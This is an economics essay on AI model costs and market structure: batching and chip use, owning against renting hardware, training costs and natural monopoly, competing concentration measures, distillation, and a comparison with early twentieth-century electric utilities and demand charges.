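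Steady demand also lets a provider rent chips at lower prices. Xia and colleagues report that a machine with eight H100s cost $98.32 an hour on demand from Amazon's cloud and $37.56 an hour with a three-year commitment. The commitment is cheaper for anyone who needs the machine more than about 38% of the time. Even the lower price is $4.70 per chip-hour, more than twice what Erdil assumed, so a customer paying it would have higher costs than those in his table.

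DeepSeek published figures for a full day of its own service in February 2025. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that the service used 278 eight-chip machines at its peak and 226.75 on average, about 82% of the peak. The Decoder reported that the company moved machines to research and training at night, when demand dropped. A firm that only answers requests cannot use its spare machines this way. DeepSeek also served 56.3% of input tokens from a cache, reusing earlier calculations when new prompts repeated old text. A small owner can do this too, but a busy service has more repeated text to reuse.

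Size doesn't guarantee busy machines, though. Users can share a batch only if they are using the same model, and large companies host many models that hardly anyone uses. *C2CServe* (2026) examined three weeks of records for 89 models at the Chinese company Alibaba and found that the median active model was idle in 96% of the hours. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately studied models that few people used at Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay. About 3,000 of the chips assigned to these models had no real traffic. The company kept the models on those chips ready in case it needed to return to an older version or run further tests.

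Shi and colleagues estimated that at most 38% of the chip time on a further 1,100 cards, which did have traffic, could go to other work. The estimate assumes that a model goes to sleep after a minute without requests, and it depends on how fast the model can wake. Their system moves a sleeping model's weights from the chip's memory to the host computer's ordinary memory, and it can bring a large model back in about four seconds. If a model took four minutes to start, as it would from disk, less than 8% of the time would be available. Half of the sleeps last about a minute or less, but most of the total sleeping time comes from sleeps of more than an hour.

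A large operator can use chips that one customer leaves idle to serve another, which the owner of a single machine usually cannot do. The operator doesn't have to own the models to do this. The independent data centres that rent out open-weight models to Hegghammer can pool demand from their customers just as OpenAI or Anthropic can.

### Where more users stop helping

Once a chip has b* requests, adding another user saves nothing more. Erdil concludes that a provider with more requests should start a second copy of the model on another chip instead of enlarging the first batch. Twice as many users then need twice as many chips. A provider with a hundred full copies has the same cost per token as a provider with one, so the formula explains why providers have to reach a certain size, but not why there should be only one provider.

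LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a free program for serving models, tried to match DeepSeek's own speeds in serving its leading open-weight model, using 96 chips in a commercial cloud. They came within 5.6% on reading prompts, assuming an even workload, and within 6.6% on writing replies, with one of DeepSeek's techniques simulated. They produced up to five times as much output as a more conventional set-up on the same chips, mostly because their method allowed batches four times as large.

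LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. The figure matches a rent of $2 an hour for each chip that generates output. It excludes idle time and the chips that process prompts, so a real service would cost more.

Most small businesses cannot afford ninety-six chips, but a medium-sized company can rent them for about $1.7 million a year. DeepSeek's users received 168 billion output tokens on the day in February 2025 that the company described. At the speeds LMSYS measured, generating those tokens would have kept about ten such clusters busy, and processing the prompts would have needed more. One company's customers were therefore enough for several efficient suppliers. Pooling demand across time zones continues to save money at larger sizes, but those savings also run out, because demand that varies by a factor of only 1.29 over the day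 leaves little more to smooth.

Long replies reduce the benefit of batching. Requests in a batch share the model's weights, but each has its own cache, a record of the conversation so far that grows with every token. *SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter model running on four chips. With replies of about 2,000 tokens, 64 simultaneous requests produced 42 times as much text per second as one request. At 32,000 tokens the gain was only 22.5 times, or 18.8 times with the SGLang serving software. The tests stopped at 64 requests, so larger batches might have gained more.

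Feng and colleagues found that 99% of replies in ordinary chat collections have fewer than about 4,000 tokens, so the loss hardly affects chatbots. It matters more for models that reason at length before they answer. A 2025 version of DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 23,000 tokens per problem from a mathematics competition.

Long replies can also leave a provider with a nearly empty batch. In one test, Feng and colleagues sent 1,000 requests to an eight-chip machine at once, 11 of them for extremely long replies. The machine finished the ordinary requests within 105 seconds, producing about 3,700 tokens a second. The other 11 kept it running for about three hours at 130 tokens a second. A busy provider mostly avoids this because new requests keep arriving, but a small owner with occasional bursts of work may not.

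In Erdil's formula, b is the number of requests, not the number of people, so a company running a few hundred agents or processing a large stack of documents overnight can fill its own batches without sharing a machine with other users. Small owners with few requests at irregular times lose the most, and this group includes most individuals.

### Owning against renting

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculated how long a firm would take to recover the price of its own hardware. They estimated how many tokens the hardware could produce in a month and what a commercial provider would charge for the same number, then found the month in which total spending on the two options would be equal. They compared nine open-weight models with services such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus.

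Small models on a single $2,000 graphics card paid for themselves within three months, the fastest in 0.3 months. Medium models on one or two data-centre chips took 2.3 to 34 months, and large models, which needed $60,000 to $240,000 of chips, took 4.3 to 69.3 months. The longest period was for Kimi K2 compared with GPT-5, by the end of which the hardware would be almost six years old.

Pan and colleagues assumed that the hardware works at full speed for eight hours every working day, which few small firms could manage. They recommended the small models to firms that use less than 10 million tokens a month, but calculated the payback period for a card producing about 127 million tokens a month. By their formula, the payback period for the small model EXAONE 4.0 against GPT-5 is about 29 months for a firm that uses 10 million, instead of 2.3.

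Pan and colleagues' assumptions about speed, by contrast, lengthen the payback period they estimate for large models. They assume that 16 chips running Kimi K2 produce 800 tokens a second, or 50 per chip, while the SGLang team got about 2,800 from each chip generating DeepSeek-V3's replies. The SGLang team's newer chips and smaller model probably explain only part of the difference, and better batching would shorten the payback period considerably. Pan and colleagues count only the price of the chips and their electricity, and leave staff and maintenance to future work.

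Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, made a cleaner comparison by pricing the same open-weight model on their own machine and on a cloud service. They put the cost of the machine, which had eight NVIDIA B300 chips, at $1.013 million over five years including power, cooling and maintenance, or about $23 an hour, and divided the hourly cost by the speed they measured. Owned hardware was between 2 and 26 times cheaper, though all three work for Lenovo, which sells servers.

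The last column below divides the owned cost in their results by the cloud price, which gives the share of full output the machine must reach before owning it costs less than using the cloud.

| Model | Cloud price per million tokens | Owned cost per million tokens at full load | Share of full output needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | $3.60 | $0.142 | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $3.60 | $0.181 | 5% |
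| Qwen3-235B | $2.15 | $0.162 | 8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.30 | $0.067 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.52 | $0.196 | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.37 | $0.192 | 52% |

Cloud prices in this table vary twelvefold, while the cost of running the models on an owned machine varies only threefold. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-32B are similar in size and cost nearly the same to run on the owned machine, yet one's cloud price is seven times the other's. The 26-fold saving therefore reflects cloud prices in late May 2026 more than any special efficiency in owning a machine.

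Even 4% is a lot of work for a machine this fast. An owner running Qwen3.5-397B would need about 150 million tokens a day to beat the cloud price, and one running Gemma 4 31B would need about 1.5 billion. Wani and colleagues assumed the machine would have enough work to spread its cost over its full output. They warn that owners with low or irregular demand will pay more per token and may still be better off with a cloud service.

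Their list of operating costs also leaves out staff. At an illustrative $200,000 a year, one engineer to look after the machine would cost about as much over five years as the machine, and would roughly double each break-even share in the table. Gemma 4 31B would then never be cheaper to own, because breaking even would take slightly more than the machine's full output. A large provider can spread the same engineer's salary over many machines.

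Cheaper cloud services also make owning hardware harder to justify. If competition cut the cloud price of Qwen3.5-397B from $3.60 to $0.37, an owner would need to process about ten times as many tokens a day to break even. Private hardware saves the most money where hosts charge far more than their costs.

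## Why few firms build frontier models

Serving a model becomes cheaper with scale only until the provider has filled its batches. The saving from spreading the fixed cost of training over more tokens has no such limit:

average cost per token = F / q + c

Here F is the cost of training the model, q is the number of tokens the model produces while it is on sale, and c is the marginal cost of one token. Once batches are full, c stays about the same, but F/q keeps falling as q grows.

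### When one firm is cheaper than two

An industry is a natural monopoly if this condition holds for every way of dividing its output between two firms:

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2)

The total cost of producing q tokens with a model is C(q) = F + cq, where F is the fixed cost of training the model and c is the cost of producing each additional token. A single firm producing q1 + q2 tokens pays F + c(q1 + q2). If two firms each train their own model and produce q1 and q2 tokens, they pay 2F + c(q1 + q2) in total, so the second firm adds F to the industry's costs.

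If a model costs $2 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to run, the effect of a second firm depends on how much customers buy.

| Tokens sold over the models' lifetime | Cost per million tokens with one firm | Cost per million tokens with two firms | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trillion | $3.00 | $5.00 | 67% |
| 10,000 trillion | $1.20 | $1.40 | 17% |
| 100,000 trillion | $1.02 | $1.04 | 2% |

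All three markets meet the definition of a natural monopoly, but in the largest one a second firm adds only 2% to costs, and customers could easily gain more than that if competition kept prices down. The ratio of training cost to market size is therefore more informative than the definition.

The example assumes that a firm's marginal cost stays constant as it grows. In the 10,000-trillion-token market, two firms would be cheaper than one if a single firm's marginal cost rose steadily from $1 for its first million tokens to more than $1.80 for its last. This could happen if a very large firm had to build on worse sites or became hard to manage. A general shortage of chips would not have this effect, because it would raise costs for two firms as much as for one.

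The example also assumes that the two models are the same. But a company may prefer one model for programming and another for customer support, in which case the money spent training the second model produces something useful. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 large companies for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that 81% were using or testing three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

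The number of developers that can survive depends on the margin on each token. If the price in the 10,000-trillion-token market is $1.50 per million, customers pay $5 billion more than the cost of running the models. That is enough to pay for two models at $2 billion each, but not three. A third developer could survive only if the price rose, the market grew or training became cheaper.

### What developers spend

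Estimates of what a frontier model costs to train are uncertain. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Epoch found that the cost of training frontier models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and expected the largest models to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If that growth continued, a 2026 model as ambitious for its time as Gemini Ultra was would cost between about $1 billion and $3.5 billion. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, and developers also pay for the trial runs before it.

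Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that companies are spending $102.5 billion a year on developing models. It also estimates that businesses worldwide spend $176.8 billion a year on using AI, so development costs equal about 58% of that revenue. Both estimates are reported in 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元*, a Chinese press report on the firm's November 2026 survey.

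The largest technology companies' capital spending is higher still. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025. Forecasts put their 2026 spending at $660 billion.

Only part of this money goes towards building models, because the data centres also answer users' requests and the companies rent out much of their capacity. A company whose model fails can let someone else use its chips, but it cannot recover what it spent on the training run, which economists call a sunk cost. A developer that rents computers, as Anthropic mostly does, can enter the market without a $100 billion building programme, though it then depends on the companies that built the data centres.

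### Scale, scope and scarce inputs

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Jai Vipra, of Cornell University, argue in a 2025 article in *Economic Policy* that model building has economies of scope as well as scale. A single model can edit text, plan a holiday and check computer code, so the developer can spread the cost of training it over several industries. Adapting the model to a particular industry takes further training, known as fine-tuning, which costs far less than the original training.

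Korinek and Vipra also identify three inputs that are hard for a newcomer to obtain:

- **Computing power.** Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the computing used in training and the quality of the resulting model. These make it less risky to spend more, because a developer can roughly predict what it will get. Nvidia supplied nearly all data-centre GPUs when they wrote.
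- **Data.** Developers are running out of good public text. By 2024, 79% of US news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software. This favours companies such as Google and Meta, which have their own stores of videos, posts and searches. Developers can also generate training text with a model, which replaces some of the data they lack with more computing.
- **Talent.** Experienced researchers want to work where there are enough chips for ambitious experiments and colleagues who know how to run them. New firms often have to pay people a premium to leave the leading labs.

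A company with more chips can attract better researchers, and better researchers can find ways to train a model with fewer chips. Much of this advantage comes from money, however, so a rich enough newcomer can buy chips and hire people. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model ranked third among AI labs on a leaderboard where users compare models' answers. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can challenge the leaders. Very few people have Musk's money, so the example shows only that billionaires and large corporations can enter the market.

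### Fierce competition and the risk of tipping

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had produced a model that ranked above the original GPT-4, and users would have preferred the top model to the second only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 seven times in under twenty months and cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92%.

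Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling the same product undercut one another until the price equals marginal cost. Firms that must recover large training costs cannot price this way indefinitely. An industry can therefore have fierce price competition and still tend towards monopoly, and the competition may be an early stage of that process.

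Digital platforms went through such a stage in the early 2000s. Many companies entered and lost money for years because each hoped to be the survivor. Eventually most gave up, and the few that remained earned monopoly profits. Economists say that a market "tips" when customers gather around one firm in this way. Korinek and Vipra examine whether the forces that tipped platform markets also apply to AI:

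- **Economies of scale and scope** are at least as large for AI models, and the cost of competing is rising much faster than it did for platforms.
- **Network effects**, which helped social networks to concentrate, are much weaker. A ChatGPT user gains little from other people using ChatGPT.
- **Data feedback** works in both markets, since developers can learn from how people use a model. User data is not the main source of improvement, though, and a lagging firm can catch up if each additional batch of data is worth less than the last.
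- **Inertia** also works in both markets, because people tend to keep using the service they know.

Unlike platforms, an AI lab can use its best model to help develop the next one. If its internal model is better than its rivals' models, it may improve faster and extend its lead. Korinek and Vipra think this could lead to a large monopoly if further progress does not become difficult too quickly. But many capable labs now use AI in their own research, so this feedback helps a leader extend its lead only if its tools are considerably better than everyone else's.

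Large technology companies could also reduce competition through vertical integration, which combines successive stages of production in one firm. Google designs its own chips, trains models on them and puts the models into Gmail and its office software. A company that owns several stages can deny rivals chips or customers, or favour its own products. But integration can also lower prices, because separate firms would each add their own markup. Korinek and Vipra also warn about arrangements short of a merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid the company $650 million for a licence, leaving Inflection a much weaker independent competitor.

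Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether the cost of building models or the market for them would grow faster. Menlo's estimates suggest that the market has grown faster so far. Business spending on AI rose about a hundredfold, from $1.7 billion a year in 2023 to $176.8 billion in September 2026. Training costs would have risen only about thirtyfold if they had continued to triple each year. Higher revenue does not guarantee higher margins, but a market that grows faster than its fixed costs should be able to support more developers.

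The number of language model developers counted by the OECD grew from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over about three years, the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The OECD cautions that AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use many more tokens than chatbots, so the cost of a finished task may rise even as tokens become cheaper.

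Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of business AI spending in 2026, up from 50% in 2025. The market could probably support more frontier developers than it does, but many customers want only the best models.

### Why measures of concentration disagree

Different researchers describe the AI market as dominated by three American firms, fairly competitive, or led by China, because they count different things.

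The most quoted figure is that Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%) together account for 88% of US enterprise use of language models through APIs, the interfaces that let a company's software send requests to a model. It comes from *2025*, the previous edition of Menlo's report, by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025). They surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies in November 2025, weighted the answers by the size of each customer, and compared the results with public financial information. They describe the figure as usage, but explain in their notes that it estimates spending.

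Menlo had a financial interest in Anthropic, which came first in its survey. Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, found that OpenAI had about 56% of large companies' spending on models. They surveyed only companies with at least $500 million in revenue and excluded AI coding startups, while Menlo's estimate also covered startups, and coding is Anthropic's strongest market. The results may therefore differ for reasons other than bias, but readers should not treat either survey as neutral evidence about who leads.

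Both surveys suggest that spending is concentrated. According to 岳's account of Menlo's next survey, by September 2026 Anthropic had 55% of API spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, a combined 95%.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's study of the AI supply chain, reaches a very different result using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

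Akimitsu puts the concentration index for developers of notable models at about 490 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 equal firms. The index uses Epoch AI's count of the models each organisation released. A model that nobody uses counts as much as ChatGPT's, so the index reflects how many organisations can build a notable model and does not measure how customers are divided among them.

Akimitsu also calculates an index of 1,149, equivalent to a market of about nine equal firms, from traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Akimitsu concludes from this that models are the least concentrated part of the AI supply chain. The same calculation with Menlo's 2026 shares gives 4,067, equivalent to about two and a half equal firms, so the conclusion depends heavily on using OpenRouter's traffic as a stand-in for the whole market.

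OpenRouter's figures exclude requests that developers send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. The service makes it easy to switch models, so its users are probably more sensitive to price than most customers. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents sent 79% of the service's tokens by November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. An agent may read the same text dozens or hundreds of times while it works, and OpenRouter counts the tokens each time.

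These features help explain how Chinese open-weight models could account for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, as Akimitsu reports. 吕 (2026) reports in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* that Chinese models processed more of OpenRouter's tokens than American ones for 27 weeks in a row up to 1 November.

Price explains much of the remaining difference. According to Menlo, businesses pay an average of 13 cents per million tokens for open models and 70 cents for closed ones. Open models supplied 19% of US businesses' tokens in September 2026. At those prices, they would account for about 4% of spending, which matches the share Menlo reports. Chinese open models made up 89% of that 4%, or about 3.6% of US businesses' spending on models.

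If every Chinese model charged the average price for open models and every American model charged the average price for closed ones, the same adjustment would reduce the Chinese share of OpenRouter from 66% of tokens to about 27% of spending. That is still far above 3.6%, because OpenRouter's customers are not typical of American business.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out | Source |
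|---|---|---|---|
| 88% with three providers, late 2025 | Estimated spending on model APIs by US businesses | Consumers and most non-US customers | Tully and colleagues |
| 95% with the same three, September 2026 | Estimated business spending on model APIs | Consumers | 岳 |
| 56% with OpenAI, January 2026 | Spending on models at 100 large companies | Startups and smaller firms | Wang and colleagues |
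| 63% with three firms, 2025 | Revenue from cloud infrastructure of every kind | Which firm's model runs on the machines, and machines that companies keep for their own use | Akimitsu |
| Index of about 490, 2025 | Number of notable models each developer released | How much anyone uses them | Akimitsu |
| Index of 1,149, July 2026 | Share of OpenRouter traffic by provider | Customers who deal with a developer directly | Akimitsu |
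| 66% for Chinese open-weight models, July 2026 | Share of OpenRouter traffic by the developer's country | Price, and all traffic elsewhere | Akimitsu |

The figures for the three large cloud companies measure something different, because cloud companies earn money from hosting websites, storing files and running other companies' models. The OECD puts their share at 74% in 2023, and Akimitsu puts it at 63% in 2025. The two sources probably define the market differently, so the gap is not good evidence that concentration fell.

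No single figure measures who controls AI. Spending shares best indicate who can finance the next model, while token shares better indicate which models do the most work. The number of developers indicates how many organisations might step in if a leader raised its prices. Even a well-chosen index cannot show whether the leading firms have market power, because customers may have moved to better products.

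### What erodes a lead

OpenAI's share of US business spending on models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, then rose to 31% in 2026. Google's share rose from 7% to 21%, then dropped to 9% within a year. Anthropic's share grew from 12% to 55% over the same three years. A company can therefore lose a large lead quickly, though in this period the leading companies lost customers mainly to one another.

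Market shares change so fast partly because new models quickly overtake old ones. The OECD found that a model offering the best performance for its price keeps that position for only a few months. Wang and colleagues found that 75% of Anthropic's large customers were using its newest models. OpenAI's customers were more likely to keep older models that still worked well enough, which gave OpenAI some protection.

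Frontier models also become obsolete quickly, which makes it more expensive to keep competing. In the 10,000-trillion-token example, training adds 20 cents to the cost of each million tokens. If a rival's model makes this one obsolete after a quarter of its expected sales, training adds 80 cents. The developer must then pay for another model before it has recovered the cost of the last one. Short leads prevent any one company from keeping a monopoly, but they also drive out companies that cannot keep paying for new models.

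Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so once a developer publishes the weights, other data centre operators can sell access to the same model without paying to train it. The natural monopoly argument therefore applies to building models but not to serving them. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising, and Korinek and Vipra add that its early models were too far behind the leaders to attract attention any other way. They note that a price of zero is economically efficient for something that costs nothing to copy. But someone still has to pay for the training, and a developer with no other business has less reason to give its models away.

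Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secret, customers can see the model's answers. In distillation, a rival sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The rival still needs chips, engineers and usually a reasonably good model to start from, but it avoids much of the work of producing good training examples.

Distillation and other shortcuts can greatly benefit a small follower. Suppose they let it train a model similar to the leader's for $200 million instead of $2 billion. It could then sell 100 trillion tokens at an average cost of $3 per million, while the leader would have to sell 1,000 trillion to reach the same average. The follower would no longer need a large market share to match the leader's average cost.

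According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models on 8 September 2026. The six include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which develops Kimi. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors.

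Officials and people in the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

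Each side has an interest in its own version. Distillation probably explains part of the catching up, since it transfers abilities that the leading models already have, but it gives a follower little help in overtaking the leader. It cannot explain DeepSeek's low serving costs, because a follower cannot learn from a model's answers how its provider arranges the chips. If the US official is right, Chinese progress should slow when American labs get better at blocking distillation, and if the others are right, it should continue much as before.

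### Four possible markets

Maximilian Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, thinks the structure of the AI market is still unsettled. In *Who Wins AI?* (December 2026), he sets out four scenarios based on how interchangeable models will become and how much capital a competitive one will need.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains, besides chip and compute suppliers |
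|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Companies that build and distribute applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure, with some room for application developers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialised fields | Low | Companies with their own data and knowledge of an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | The leading labs and the largest technology companies |

Gahntz concludes that only the Big AI scenario would justify the leading labs' valuations. Investors in these labs are paying for large, lasting profits, which require customers to have few good alternatives and newcomers to struggle to create them. In the Generic AI scenario, many companies could build an equally good model, so prices would fall towards cost. In the Brent Crude AI scenario, named after the oil benchmark, only very large companies can afford to build the models, but customers do not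 care whose model they use. A lab could therefore have few competitors and still earn little from its model.

The evidence on whether models are interchangeable is mixed. Businesses pay more than five times as much per token for closed models as for open ones, which they would not do if they thought the two were equivalent. But OpenRouter's customers use cheaper Chinese models for a large share of their work. The best model may be worth a premium for difficult programming but not for sorting emails, in which case different parts of the market will follow different scenarios.

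The evidence on capital points more clearly towards Big AI or Brent Crude AI. Training costs have grown for years, and total spending on development is around $100 billion a year. Distillation and published weights reduce the cost of following the leaders but not the cost of building a frontier model. Business spending in late 2026 looks most like Big AI, because three labs receive almost all the API money and customers pay extra for their models. The labs' investors need this to continue, but any one lab's position is uncertain. Google's share fell from 21% to 9% in a year.

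Suppliers of chips and computing gain in all four of Gahntz's scenarios, because models need both to run, whoever builds them. These suppliers also face fewer competitors than the labs do. According to Akimitsu, one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins those chips to their memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

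These suppliers' power over price depends on their share of the final cost. Akimitsu shows that if an input makes up 40% of a product's cost, a 10% rise in its price adds about 4% to the product's cost. Accelerators are a large part of the cost of AI, so their maker can take a share of the industry's revenue by charging more. China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply of gallium, a metal used in chips. Gallium makes up almost none of the cost of AI, so China can put little pressure on the industry by raising the price, but it can refuse to sell, as it did when it banned exports to the United States in 2024.

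## What happened when factories stopped making their own electricity

Sharing a costly machine among many customers was an established business long before computers. At the start of the twentieth century, American factories, railways, mines and the public library in Newark, New Jersey, had their own electric plants, which engineers called isolated plants. Companies that supplied many customers from central stations wanted to replace them. By 1929 central stations had more than three-quarters of the country's generating capacity. Many people expect AI to follow the same course.

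### From the factory's own engine to the central station

A typical factory of the 1880s had a single steam engine or water wheel that turned iron shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Electric motors gradually took over this work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

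The first factories to use electricity mostly generated their own. In 1909, 64% of motor capacity in manufacturing ran on electricity generated on site. By 1919, 57% ran on electricity from utilities. Since many machines still had no electric motor, purchased electricity drove about 9% of all factory machinery capacity in 1909 and about 30% in 1919.

Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a longer version of the same study, gives each kind of owner's generating capacity in megawatts.

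| Year | Factories | Railways, mines, farms and services | Electric utilities | Utilities' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 1,350 | 2,748 | 2,708 | 40% |
| 1912 | 2,485 | 3,327 | 5,163 | 47% |
| 1917 | 3,705 | 2,792 | 8,990 | 58% |
| 1929 | 7,467 | 1,398 | 29,828 | 77% |
| 1939 | 10,339 | 244 | 38,847 | 79% |

Devine's table gives factories only about a fifth of American generating capacity in both 1907 and 1929, though their own capacity grew more than fivefold in between. Railways, mines and other businesses gave up most of their generating plants. This differs from the usual account, which the technology writer Nicholas Carr gives in *Power shift*, a post on his blog Rough Type. He writes that manufacturers' own generators produced most American electricity in 1910 and that companies had shut most of them down twenty years later. Carr cites the same research by Richard DuBoff that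 Devine's table draws on.

Some factory generators may have stood in reserve, so factories may have bought more of their electricity than the table's capacity figures suggest. Even so, the central stations grew mainly by meeting new demand. Few manufacturers would write off a generator that still worked, and utilities found it easier to sell to firms that were building new factories. Many small firms could not afford a power plant and had been renting shaft power along with floor space in large buildings. Similarly, most people who pay for ChatGPT or Claude never owned a machine that could do the work.

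### Why a busy plant was a cheap plant

Large engines burned much less coal than small ones for the same work. Devine gives 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour for engines of 5 to 10 horsepower, and as little as 1.5 pounds for engines of 500 to 1,000. Small engines also needed an attendant. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell told the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia that the attendant's daily wage would buy five horsepower of electric drive.

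The steam turbine widened the gap because it cost less per unit of capacity than a steam engine, and that cost fell faster with size. Turbines made up about 10% of utilities' capacity in 1902 and 52% in 1917. Between 1902 and 1932, the fuel burned per kilowatt-hour at an average American power station fell by 78%.

A large turbine was cheap only if it had enough to do. Samuel Insull, who became president of the Chicago Edison Company in 1893 and later ran its successor, Commonwealth Edison, organised his business around the load factor, which is a plant's average output divided by its peak. The owner pays interest and depreciation on every kilowatt of capacity all year, whether or not anyone uses it:

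capital cost per kilowatt-hour = yearly capital cost per kilowatt / (8,760 hours × load factor)

Suppose each kilowatt of generating capacity has a capital cost of $25 a year. At a load factor of 10%, it produces 876 kilowatt-hours a year, at a capital cost of 2.9 cents each. If people use the same machine more and the load factor rises to 40%, it produces 3,504 kilowatt-hours, at 0.7 cents each.

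Early electricity companies mostly sold light, so their plants were little used during the day and their load factors were poor. Neufeld (1987), in *Price Discrimination and the Adoption of the Electricity Demand Charge*, cites a government survey of 1897 and 1898 in which lighting brought in 88% of the income that companies reported by type of service. Motors ran during working hours, so the Edison company had encouraged their use since the 1880s. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company went further and offered to lend motors to manufacturers and install them free of charge.

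Customers also reach peak demand at different times. If a factory needs 1,000 kilowatts in the morning and 200 in the evening, and a district of homes and theatres needs the reverse, two isolated plants must have 2,000 kilowatts of capacity between them. A central station can serve both with 1,200. Insull bought up small companies and merged their customers into one system partly for this reason, and AI providers save money in the same way when they pool users in different time zones.

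Central stations had to run wires to every customer, a cost that isolated plants avoided. Giberson's *The Central Station and the Isolated Plant* quotes a 1907 article in which the engineer H. S. Knowlton mocked the "wretched load factors" of private plants but also pointed out that the cost of distribution limited how low a central station could set its prices. A second company would have had to run its own wires down the same streets, which gave the first one a local monopoly. Sending text over the internet costs almost nothing, so an AI provider has neither the extra cost nor the protection from competitors.

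### Why some customers paid less

Between 1905 and 1915, many utilities adopted a demand charge instead of charging everyone the same price per kilowatt-hour. They billed customers partly for the electricity they used and partly for the most power they drew at any one time. Neufeld gives the example of a monthly tariff of $2.50 for each kilowatt of a customer's maximum demand, plus 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A customer who draws at most one kilowatt and uses 300 kilowatt-hours in a month pays $17.50, or 5.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A customer with the same maximum who uses only 100 kilowatt-hours pays $7.50, or 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

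The demand charge seems to follow Insull's reasoning, since customers who make better use of the capacity pay less. But it had a flaw that puzzled later economists. A central station needs enough capacity for the moment when its customers' combined use is highest, while the charge depended on each customer's own maximum, whenever it came. A bakery that ran its machines at three in the morning, when the station had plenty of spare capacity, paid as much for its peak as a theatre that needed power in the evening. Economists have usually treated the charge as a mistaken attempt to make customers pay for peak use.

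Neufeld argues that the demand charge was a sophisticated way to charge customers different prices. Industry then got its electricity mainly from isolated plants, which factories ran for themselves, so a utility had to take the customer's own generator into account when setting its price. The demand charge had the same two parts as the costs of a private plant, which were a fixed cost for each kilowatt of capacity and a running cost for each kilowatt-hour.

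Suppose a private plant costs $30 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, plus 2 cents in fuel and other running costs for each kilowatt-hour. A factory with a load factor of 10% would pay about 5.4 cents a kilowatt-hour to make its own electricity, and one with a load factor of 40% would pay about 2.9 cents. Suppose also that both factories need power only when the central station has spare capacity, so that serving either costs the station 1 cent a kilowatt-hour. The station can charge the first factory up to 5.4 cents but has to offer the second less than 2.9 cents, because the second could more easily leave.

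Utilities had other reasons to like the demand charge. Insull told other electricity executives in 1898 that he had a financial interest in the patents of Arthur Wright, who devised one form of the charge. They were debating whether to charge by maximum demand or by time of day. Time-of-day prices would have followed the station's costs more closely.

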